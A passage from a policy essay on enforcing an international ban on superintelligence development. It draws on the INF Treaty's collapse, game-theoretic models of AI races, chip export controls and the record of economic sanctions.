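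The formula in the previous section helps to explain the failure. By 2014 detection was certain and so was some kind of response, but no response under consideration could physically stop the programme. With *p* and *r* at 1 and *s* at 0, the condition for cheating reduces to *G* > *C*, so Russia would carry on as long as it gained more from the missile than it lost from the penalties. Export restrictions on two arms manufacturers were a small penalty, and Russia could tolerate critical statements from NATO.

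The military response might have hurt Russia more. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union refused to give up its intermediate-range missiles until the United States began deploying its own in Europe, and some in Washington hoped that a new American missile would have the same effect. In 2017, however, the United States had only a research programme. Even in March 2019 the Pentagon expected to need about 18 months after a first test to field a cruise missile and at least five years to field a ballistic one, and it had not asked any ally to host them. A Pentagon official had also weakened the threat in 2015 by telling Congress that some of the planned investments would go ahead whatever Russia did, so Russia had little reason to give up its missile to avoid them.

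Some analysts proposed suspending New START as well. This would have threatened something Russia valued, but Russia could have responded by stopping the inspections and data exchanges that gave the United States information about Russian long-range nuclear forces. The United States did not suspend the treaty.

### Rival explanations of the collapse

One explanation is that the United States had no effective penalty short of withdrawal, which would hardly have punished Russia. Stephen Rademaker, a former American arms control official, warned Congress in July 2014 that Russia might welcome an American exit and that it would be a mistake to reward Russia with one. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had already told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. Russia could have left legally on six months'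 notice, but Coats believed that it stayed to keep the United States bound while it quietly built its own force. Iklé had described this advantage of cheating in 1961.

Russia says that it did not violate the treaty and that the Americans wanted a pretext to leave. The denial is weak for the reasons above, but the charge about motive is better supported. John Bolton had argued as early as 2014 that the United States should treat Russia's breach as "an opportunity to withdraw", and in October 2018, as Trump's national security adviser, he took the decision to Moscow. Less than a year earlier, the same administration had called the treaty a pillar of international security. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019), neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty after Trump's announcement. The State Department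 counts more than six senior-level meetings with Russian officials in the final six months, but by then Washington would accept only the destruction of the missile, and Moscow would not discuss it.

China's missiles gave both governments a reason to leave the treaty. It bound only the United States and the successor states of the Soviet Union, while China built many missiles in the banned range. Trump named China alongside Russia when he announced the withdrawal, and Putin had complained in 2016 that almost all of Russia's neighbours had such missiles while none of America's did. In 2007 the two countries had jointly supported opening the treaty to every country with these weapons, but no one joined, and China said again in 2019 that it was not interested. China's missiles do not fully explain the American decision, though, since the United States could reach the same targets from ships and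 aircraft without breaking the treaty.

The explanations are more compatible than their advocates admit. The lack of a serious penalty explains why Russia kept the missile from 2013 to 2018, while two American administrations were saying they wanted the treaty to survive. The United States wanted the freedom to deploy missiles in Asia, which helps explain why it then left instead of applying pressure for a few more years. A different American president might have kept the treaty in force longer, but there is little sign that Russia would have obeyed it.

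### New missiles on both sides

The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after the treaty ended, and a ballistic missile that December. Russia promised not to deploy missiles with the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there, and invited NATO to do the same. NATO refused because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729, although France thought the offer might be worth discussing.

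The two sides did move closer to a bargain. Liang (2025) recounts in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that Putin proposed in October 2020 to let inspectors verify that there were no 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in exchange for visits to the American sites in Romania and Poland. In the winter of 2021–22, Washington said it was willing to discuss limits and transparency measures. Washington broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine.

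In 2024 the US Army took a launcher called Typhon to the Philippines for exercises. Typhon uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks from land, which the INF Treaty would have forbidden. This shows that Russia's worry about the Mk-41 was not absurd, though it doesn't prove that the site in Romania could fire Tomahawks. In July 2025 Typhon units took part in exercises in Australia, where the Army also deployed Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile, abroad for the first time. The United States had agreed to station both systems in Germany from 2026, and in July 2025 Germany said it was interested in buying its own Typhon launchers.

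On 4 August 2025 Russia's Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium. The ministry claimed that Western deployments posed a direct threat to Russia (TASS, *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment*). It also said that the conditions for restraint "have disappeared" (translated in the Kyiv Independent, *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short, intermediate range missiles*), and it blamed NATO for refusing to match the original offer (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate- and shorter-range missiles*, 2025).

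The moratorium had probably meant little for some time. The United States told its allies in 2019 that Russia had deployed four battalions of the 9M729, and Liang reports that Russia may since have deployed a fifth. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Putin said three days before the announcement that serial production of the missile had begun, and Belarus expected to receive it in 2026.

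### What carries over to limits on AI

An AI agreement would also contain exceptions that a violator could combine. The MIRI draft allows medium-sized training runs with approval, and research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. A laboratory could develop a more efficient training method in a permitted medical project, then use it in a general-purpose system that stayed under the computation limit. Each activity might look legal until somebody established that they belonged to the same programme, which took American intelligence about three years in the case of the 9M729.

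The argument over the Mk-41 would probably recur too, and be worse. The United States said that software and some equipment distinguished its legal launcher from an illegal one, and Russia did not believe it. The chips that answer users' questions can also train a new model, so governments would often be arguing about how a machine was being used rather than what kind of machine it was. Inspectors on site could help, and the MIRI draft would keep them there permanently, whereas the INF inspectors left before Russia started work on the 9M729. But a government that learned of a secret project from a spy or a hacked computer would still have to choose between revealing its source and asking other governments to trust it.

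The INF Treaty differs most from a limit on AI in how much a single violation could gain. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, wrote in early 2017 that Russia's violation would not give it a "significant military advantage". Russia could already hit European cities with bombers and long-range missiles, and a few battalions of cruise missiles did not change who would win a war. The United States could therefore spend six years on meetings at little risk. A government that expected a superintelligence to bring it permanent dominance would be far more tempted to cheat, but other governments would also have far stronger reasons to stop it. The INF case gives no evidence about whether the cheater or the other governments would prevail, because neither side ever had that much at stake.

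Russia could also have reversed its violation at any time until August 2019 by destroying the missiles under the treaty's existing procedures. No such procedure would work on a trained model once copies were in circulation.

The MIRI draft's deadlines would improve on the Special Verification Commission. Russia took four years to admit that its 9M729 missile existed, and the draft would have given it five days to explain itself. But Russia could have vetoed any finding against the missile if the council judging it had been bound by the draft's unanimity rule.

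## Whether an agreement can hold by reciprocity alone

Every party to a treaty can threaten to do whatever the other side does, and it needs no council, sanctions or bombers to carry out the threat. Russia, for example, could have vetoed a finding against its missile, but it could not have stopped the United States from building missiles of its own. If the threat were enough to prevent violations, an AI agreement would be self-enforcing, meaning that each party would keep it because breaking it would leave that party worse off.

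Iklé thought the threat of ending an agreement was a weak deterrent, since a violator who gets caught ends up no worse off than if nobody had signed. But if both governments fear an unrestrained race to superintelligence, the prospect of restarting it could be enough to make them comply without any coercion.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theorists analyse this choice with four payoffs. Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain themselves or to race. If both restrain themselves, each gets R (the reward). If both race, each gets P (the punishment). If only one races, it gets T (the temptation) and the other gets S (the sucker's payoff).

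In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for a state is to race while the other holds back, followed by mutual restraint, mutual racing, and holding back while the other races. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is the best outcome for each state. The name comes from a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. A state in a stag hunt has no reason to cheat a partner who keeps the deal, but it will race if it expects the partner to race.

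| Game | R | T | P | S | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Hold back | Race |

Governments may also have no reason to sign an agreement if they think the risk of disaster is low enough. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always race earn more in each round than two who are always careful. Over the whole game, the racing pair expect 68 points each and the careful pair 59, before allowing for the risk of a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Mutual caution gives a higher expected score only if that risk is above about 13%.

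### The threat to race in return

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise to reciprocate is useless because there is no later round in which to keep it. If the game repeats, each state can restrain itself until the other violates the agreement, and race in every round after that. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. δ is low if leaders are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round.

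A state that keeps the deal receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats receives T once and P from then on. It will keep the deal if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose each of two governments gets 3 per round if both comply, 1 if both cheat, and 5 if it cheats while the other complies, and that one violation ends cooperation permanently. Complying is then worthwhile only if a government values the next round at least half as much as the current one, and most governments could meet that threshold. If the payoff for cheating alone rises to 50, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.96. If a round lasts a year and a president cares nothing for what happens after leaving office, a 5% chance of losing office in any year would be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

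Slow detection makes the condition harder to meet, because the cheat collects T for longer. If the other side takes three rounds to notice, the thresholds rise to 0.79 and 0.986. Fast detection makes the condition easier to meet. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses this to answer the objection that AI agreements would be unstable. It argues that if one party abandoned a verified agreement overnight, the other could do the same, which makes it hard for a cheat to build up a large lead.

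Even when the condition holds, restraint is only one possible outcome. Two states that each expect the other to race will keep racing, however patient they are.

In November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons with no treaty or inspectors, relying almost entirely on reciprocity. The pause lasted nearly three years. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and within days it began a long series of tests that included the largest explosion ever set off. The United States resumed underground testing about two weeks after the first Soviet test. The threat of American tests had not kept Moscow from breaking the pause, but relying on that threat was an acceptable risk for the United States because a few months of extra testing could not win the Cold War for the Soviet Union.

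### When one defection ends the game

Reciprocity might not be enough to deter a state from building a superintelligence. Suppose a violator who finishes before anyone reacts becomes permanently dominant, and so receives T, the payoff for defecting while others cooperate, in every later round. The others can't punish it by racing, because they have already lost. Greater patience wouldn't make a leader easier to deter, since a leader who cares more about the future will also value permanent dominance more.

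What matters now is the chance, *c*, that the others catch the violator and restart their own programmes in time. If they do, the violator gets P in each round, and otherwise it gets T. It will comply if *c*P + (1 − *c*)T is no more than R, which means

*c* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

This is the same fraction as before, but it now sets a minimum for *c*, the chance of a timely response. That minimum is 50% when T is 5 and 96% when T is 50. If a breakout succeeds faster than anyone can respond, *c* is zero and the threat to race in return does not deter anyone who wants to cheat.

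*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pact in which a leading country and a follower both pause, and either can restart if it catches the other advancing in secret. In the main example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause (R), 3.2 if it cheats undetected (T), 1.0 if both race (P) and 0.6 if it pauses while the other cheats (S). These payoffs come from assumed values for survival and control and assumed risks of catastrophe (10% if both countries pause, 40% if both race). A 32% chance of timely detection is then enough to make cheating worse than complying, on average. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so the agreement would be safe only as long as both governments concluded that cheating was not worth the risk.

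The agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a secret programme would catch up faster the later it started. The follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. Inspectors would have to work increasingly hard to catch it in time, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. If the follower had as many chips as the leader and was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at that monitoring cost the agreement could not start. The dates depend on invented payoffs and costs. Still, they are a good argument for the cap on chip production that the MIRI draft allows, because the catch-up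 time shrinks only while the stock of chips grows.

Gan's most awkward result for reciprocity is that the threat to retaliate may not be credible. A country that discovers cheating will restart its programme only if racing is better than being left behind (P is higher than S). Gan also ran the model with the risks from the scenario it is based on, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race, so the follower has no reason to believe the threat, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower from cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. The danger that makes both countries want an agreement can therefore also make the threat to retaliate hard to believe. A country that cannot credibly threaten to race needs another way to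 respond.

### Whether violators mean to cheat

All these models treat a violation as a decision to cheat. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that violations usually have other causes. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and most of them then keep most of their promises. When they fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the money or skills to comply, or because big social and economic changes take time. Sanctions fix none of these problems, so the paper recommends openness, technical help and patient discussion of disputes, an approach now known as the managerial school.

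There is good evidence that agreements can survive some violations. Many developing countries missed the first reporting deadlines of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because they had nobody to collect the figures. The other parties responded by helping them. Underground nuclear tests sometimes leaked radioactive debris across borders, which the 1963 test ban forbade. Washington and Moscow complained to each other about these leaks but did not treat them as a reason to abandon the treaty.

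George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high and that governments rarely enforced treaties, but argued that this was because most treaties are shallow, requiring states to do little more than they would have done anyway. A deep treaty requires a real sacrifice, so states have more to gain from cheating and it takes a stronger punishment to deter them. They pointed to trade, where governments strengthened enforcement as they made deeper commitments. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, signed in 1972, was a shallow treaty. It froze the number of missile launchers at roughly what each side had built or was building, and let both put more warheads on each missile, which they did.

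High compliance is also weak evidence that compliance would continue without enforcement. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay in favour of an AI treaty, opens with P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue ultimately depends on a gun. Most taxpayers never face force, but they might not keep paying if the state couldn't use it.

The two schools are partly describing different kinds of violation, and both would occur under an AI agreement. A small country might lose track of some chips, or a company might misread the definition of a training run, and the Chayeses' methods would suit these cases well. But a ban on training runs that companies already carry out would be a very deep agreement, requiring the United States and China to give up what both consider the most valuable technology of the century. Patient discussion did not get Russia to remove its 9M729 missiles, because Russia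 had built them on purpose.

### The argument that a race defeats itself

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume that a state would gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) denies this for superintelligence. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue from these same premises that racing is a mistake.

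To win a race to superintelligence, a state would have to get past three dangers. If a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the project survived, the state might lose control of a system stronger than any army, built quickly and under pressure to neglect safety. And if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would hold so much power that American democracy probably would not last.

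Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The payoffs in the second row of the table above are theirs. Because R is higher than T, a state has no reason to cheat even if the game is played only once, provided it has a little trust in its rival. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the rival has at least a one in nine chance of restraining itself. Verification could therefore be far from perfect, and they think enforcement would probably be unnecessary.

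The low figure depends on setting the payoff for being betrayed (S) at 0, just one point below mutual racing. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that falling under a rival's total control is among the worst things that can happen to a state. If S were −50, a state would need to be 86% sure that its rival would cooperate before cooperating itself. The game would still be a stag hunt, but cooperation would be much more fragile, and a few ambiguous satellite photographs could restart the race.

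They also give an example of a rational state that builds a superintelligence anyway. In it, the United States is 90% sure that it can control a superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds, because a 10% risk of disaster is better than a 20% risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision, but only because the United States in the example wants to survive and sees no benefit in winning. A government that also wanted to dominate might build regardless.

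Katzke and Futerman suggest that the prospect of war between the great powers "may be enforcement enough". This is not quite a case for reciprocity alone, because war is coercion even if no treaty provides for it. It also raises the problem of deterring nuclear-armed states by threatening to sabotage or attack their projects.

### Why rivals may race anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes similar assumptions about decisive victory and shared ruin and predicts a race. In his model, two equally capable rivals are close to deploying a very powerful AI. The leader, who deploys first, pays a cost *I*. If the system turns out to be safe, which happens with probability *π*, the leader wins a prize *V* and the follower gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose *D*. The leader's expected payoff is therefore *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is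 −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The loss appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Suppose the prize is 100, the cost 10, the chance of safety 80% and the loss 1,000. Leading is worth −130 and following −200, so each rival would rather lead. If the loss is ten times larger, the payoffs become −1,930 and −2,000, and leading is still better by 70. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which rivals prefer to lead even though leading has a negative expected payoff. With a loss of 1,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and it widens as the loss grows.

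Mutual suspicion increases the incentive to race. If each rival believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%, following is worth −300 and the advantage of leading grows from 70 to 170. The government that most fears its rival's system may therefore hurry the most. Tan doubts that monitoring would solve the problem. It would reassure both sides while neither was close to deploying, but a state that saw its rival about to finish might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own. He suggests sharing the prize, which would remove the reason to hurry if the loser received half, but a winner with total military dominance could break its promise to share.

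The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one state waits, its rival deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. The follower therefore still suffers the loss. The comparison leaves out the case in which both hold back. If mutual restraint is worth 0, then in the example deploying alone gives −130, racing with an even chance of coming first gives −165, and being left behind gives −200. These payoffs form a stag hunt. The upper edge of the suicide region is exactly where deploying alone stops being worse than mutual restraint. Throughout the region, then, a state would hold back if it were sure that its rival would too, and Tan's model describes what happens when states lack that trust.

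Tan himself contrasts his model with the one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which looks at states deciding whether to accelerate in the first place. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downside of accelerating exceeds the advantage of being first, though states may still race. Tan assumes that the race has begun and that the rival is already accelerating. His assumption seems closer to the situation in December 2026, but that is a reason to seek assurances early and doesn't show that they would fail.

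### What leaders believe about winning and losing control

Trust can help only if leaders would hold back when they were sure their rivals would too, and this depends on what they believe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares the payoffs, assuming that nobody gains or loses if nobody builds. A state that builds alone gains *W* if it keeps control of the AI and loses *D* if it does not, so it prefers restraint when it believes the chance of losing control is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good, this threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, in which each state would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. Below it, a state would build even if it trusted its rival completely.

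Katzke and Futerman assume that rational states care about survival and believe a race threatens it, which puts those states above this threshold. Leaders who expect to control the AI they build and want the power it would bring are below it. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where reciprocity works only if others can catch a violation in time.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated similar thresholds for a race in which the winner takes everything and racing adds a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two states are equally matched and fairly sure what it takes to build a superintelligence, a mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. But a state would pause while its rival raced only if catastrophe were almost 9 times as bad. Between those figures, a state would pause only if it trusted its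 rival to pause too. A state that is well behind is harder to persuade than the leader, because racing is its only real chance of winning. These results probably make a pause look easier than it would be, since in the model a pause still ends with one state safely building a superintelligence, which no state could do under an indefinite ban.

Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the danger they perceive rather than the actual danger. This is the most serious objection to relying on reciprocity. If MIRI is right that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, nobody gains by cheating, but a leader who believes otherwise will still cheat. American and Soviet leaders feared nuclear war without having to settle a scientific dispute, because they had seen Hiroshima and knew the other side could strike back. Nobody has seen a superintelligence escape control,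 and the first clear demonstration might come too late to act on.

Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions are moving in the right direction. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, and the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. They concede that the room for a moratorium still looks small, and the events of 2026 suggest the same. Even after the Hugging Face break-in, Trump warned against regulation and his treasury secretary wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, so apparently neither thinks that winning would kill them.

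An agreement can hold by reciprocity alone only if each government fears the AI race and believes that the other fears it too. If Chinese leaders put the risk of losing control of AI at 50% and American leaders put it at 2%, China might gladly hold back in return for American restraint, but it would have little reason to expect that restraint.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's two leaders, accepts this. Its page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* says that no country would reject one if it understood the threat, but allows that a government might believe it faces a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and be reckless enough to take the gamble. By the formula above, that government would go ahead unless it thought extinction was more than 19 times as bad as victory was good. The page therefore calls for strict enforcement,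 with military force if necessary, and expects countries that fear superintelligence to change the incentives of those that do not.

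## Economic pressure on violators and on states that refuse to join

Without using force, countries that fear superintelligence could withhold the chips and machines that a forbidden project needs, or penalize its government for going ahead, for instance by cutting off trade. In the formula used earlier, withholding supplies raises *s*, the chance that a response stops the project, while sanctions raise *C*, the penalty. Suppose the project is worth 100 to a government that faces a 95% chance of a response. If the response can't stop the project, the penalty has to exceed 105 to deter the government, but if the response has a 90% chance of stopping it, a penalty of a little over 15 is enough.

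### How holdouts could undermine an agreement

In an essay on countries that stay outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team lists several ways a holdout could damage it without building a superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor every holdout, and the cost would be highest at the start, when there are few members and many countries to watch. That could discourage small countries from joining. A member could secretly move forbidden research to a holdout's territory. Researchers could move there too, and because so few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful of them could transform a small programme.

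Companies in holdout states would not have to pay for monitoring, so they could undercut competitors in member states. Those competitors might then lobby their own governments to stay out. The team expects companies in holdout states to lobby against joining too, because they would keep the profits from a very capable AI but would not pay for the damage if it killed everyone.

Holdouts could also keep improving chips and algorithms, which would shrink the cluster needed for dangerous training. If members learned that a holdout was close to a superintelligence and doubted that anyone could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and race. This seems the most serious of these dangers, because a panic could end the agreement even if the holdout's project would have failed.

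### Controlling the supply of chips

The coalition's main tool would be its control of chips. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three factories can run the process used for most AI chips. Those factories print the circuits with ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market. If the United States, China and their close partners acted together, hardly anyone else could make a modern AI chip. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, might not be able to sign a treaty alongside China. But the drafters note that it already follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts nuclear inspections without being a party.

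The draft agreement sets a "presumption of denial" for any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a holdout. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment between them would need the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, because a country could otherwise join, build a chip industry and leave. Holdouts could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would check what they ran. Under the proposal, the coalition could ban this too if necessary, and even block holdouts from using members' AI models over the internet.

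Holdouts would keep the chips they already had, but the MIRI team expects these to break down or become obsolete. If a holdout had 10,000 H100s, lost a fifth of them each year and could not replace any, the chips would perform about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP over their remaining life at the speed assumed earlier, too little for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The full 10,000 could still reach the much lower Strict Threshold in three days, and the thousand or so left after ten years could reach it in a month.

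Better algorithms could make up for the lost chips. If the holdout's researchers cut the computation they needed by a fifth each year, its shrinking stock of chips would remain just as useful. If they matched the recent worldwide pace of a threefold cut each year, a project that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take under 4 × 10²⁵ in three years, and the remaining chips could finish it in about seven months. The MIRI team thinks that a country with little computing power would need many years to make that much progress. This is plausible if most of the world's AI researchers have stopped, so the ban on research is as important as the ban on selling chips. The draft therefore forbids members and their citizens to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved to a holdout to continue it would risk arrest, and the coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer work.

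### Rewards and penalties

The draft also tries to make membership attractive. Members could own and make AI chips under supervision, and could use the coalition's computing centres for approved purposes. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay more of the costs. Countries that stayed out would get none of these benefits, and members would ban imports of their AI services so that cheap, unmonitored companies lost their advantage. If a country with many chips still refused to join, members could restrict its trade, refuse visas to its citizens and impose general economic sanctions. They could use the same sanctions on a member that broke the rules.

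The MIRI team is optimistic about economic pressure because most countries with many AI chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. But the plan requires the two governments to agree on whom to punish, and each would sometimes have to punish its own friends.

### What chip controls have done to China

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. These controls are the closest thing to a real test of supply denial. However, China is a much harder target than most holdouts would be, and the United States wanted to keep China behind in AI rather than stop its AI development.

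Smugglers have found ways around the controls. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes prosecutions involving companies that looked legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. One inspection involved 2,107 servers. At eight chips per server, a common design, that many servers would hold nearly 17,000 chips, which could reach the Strict Threshold in under two days if they were H100s. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips also reached universities on an American blacklist.

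In November 2026, fifteen security and AI policy specialists, including a former inspector general of the CIA, asked the US Justice Department to investigate whether NVIDIA had kept selling to customers after learning that they were diverting chips to China (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the US Commerce Department itself approved sales of the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant.

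Enforcing a treaty that bans training runs above a fixed size requires tight control of smuggling, because one large shipment may contain enough chips for a banned run. A government that only wants to stay ahead can tolerate some smuggling, as long as its rival gets far fewer chips than it does.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies have replaced many of the missing chips with their own. By Mills's figures, NVIDIA's share of China's market fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese chips had passed 50% by July 2026 but are still less useful for the most demanding work. Memory is a particular weakness. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese memory manufacturer yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, although Huawei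 ships its own and has not said who makes it.

Four years of controls by the country that designs most of the world's AI chips did not stop China, a large and determined economy, from training powerful models. DeepSeek's R1 exceeded the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only some months behind the best American ones. This small gap does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been without them.

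China's progress in AI chips could help or hurt the MIRI plan, depending on whether China joins. As a member, it could stop its own companies from supplying holdouts, but if it stayed out, holdouts would have another source of chips. Huawei was already exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), although its next chip, due in 2027, will still trail NVIDIA's best.

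### How often sanctions succeed

Punishment, the other form of pressure, has a much longer record. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 174 cases of sanctions, imposed or threatened, between 1914 and 2000. For each case, they judged whether the countries using sanctions got what they wanted and whether the sanctions contributed. Sanctions succeeded in about a third of the cases, though the rate depended a good deal on their goal.

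In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) had already re-examined an earlier edition of the same study, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of the successes, or about 4% of all cases. In 18 of the others, he argued, force or the threat of it had settled the dispute. He found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession, and he judged that six were not economic sanctions and three were unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the study, disputed his recount, and he defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (Pape, 1998).

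Much of the disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions work on their own, whereas Hufbauer and colleagues also counted cases in which sanctions helped other measures to work. The second question is more relevant to a coalition that would keep force in reserve, but Pape's figure is the better guide to what sanctions could do if the coalition were unwilling to fight. That figure is very low. He thinks this is because nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners, capable governments find substitutes for lost imports, and unpopular rulers pass the suffering on to their opponents.

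Pape also distinguished sanctions from a strategic embargo, which denies an enemy particular goods to hold back its military. Withholding AI chips is an embargo of this kind, so his count of failed sanctions is little evidence of whether it would work.

Both studies start from disputes in which someone imposed or openly threatened sanctions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this selection hides most of the successes. A government that depends on the United States and expects sanctions will not start a nuclear weapons programme, so it never appears among the cases. The governments that go ahead are those with little to lose, and sanctions then fail to stop them. If twenty countries wanted the bomb, and the threat of sanctions deterred fifteen while five built it despite sanctions, a study of imposed sanctions would find five failures and no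 successes.

Miller tested the argument on worldwide data from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes. He found that the threat of sanctions had deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made it credible, but that sanctions had not stopped programmes already under way. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did afterwards. Dependence on the United States mattered a great deal in the case of South Korea, which dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976 after the United States threatened the alliance that protected it from North Korea.

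The drop in new programmes has other possible causes. The reviewers in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, mostly accept that sanctions helped. But one, Julia Macdonald, points out that exporters of nuclear technology began to restrict their sales in the same years, which makes it hard to tell the two effects apart. Another, Andrew Coe, argues that American pressure worked because the Soviet Union was also holding back its allies. In his view, if either superpower had let its allies get nuclear weapons, the other would have done the same.

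Coe's objection is encouraging for the MIRI plan, which would have the United States and China cooperate in much the same way, but discouraging for any plan in which the United States acts alone.

Miller added a further condition in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank. A government has to believe that the sanctions will end if it complies. Iraq got rid of its weapons and remained under sanctions. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO's bombing helped to overthrow its leader. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran while Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement. A country that the coalition asked to hand over its chips would know about these cases, and would probably want some of its rewards before it complied.

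### North Korea

The MIRI team cites North Korea as a good example of how the world can treat a country that pursues a dangerous technology, since most of the world imposed "crippling sanctions" on it. The example is odd because North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the sanctions.

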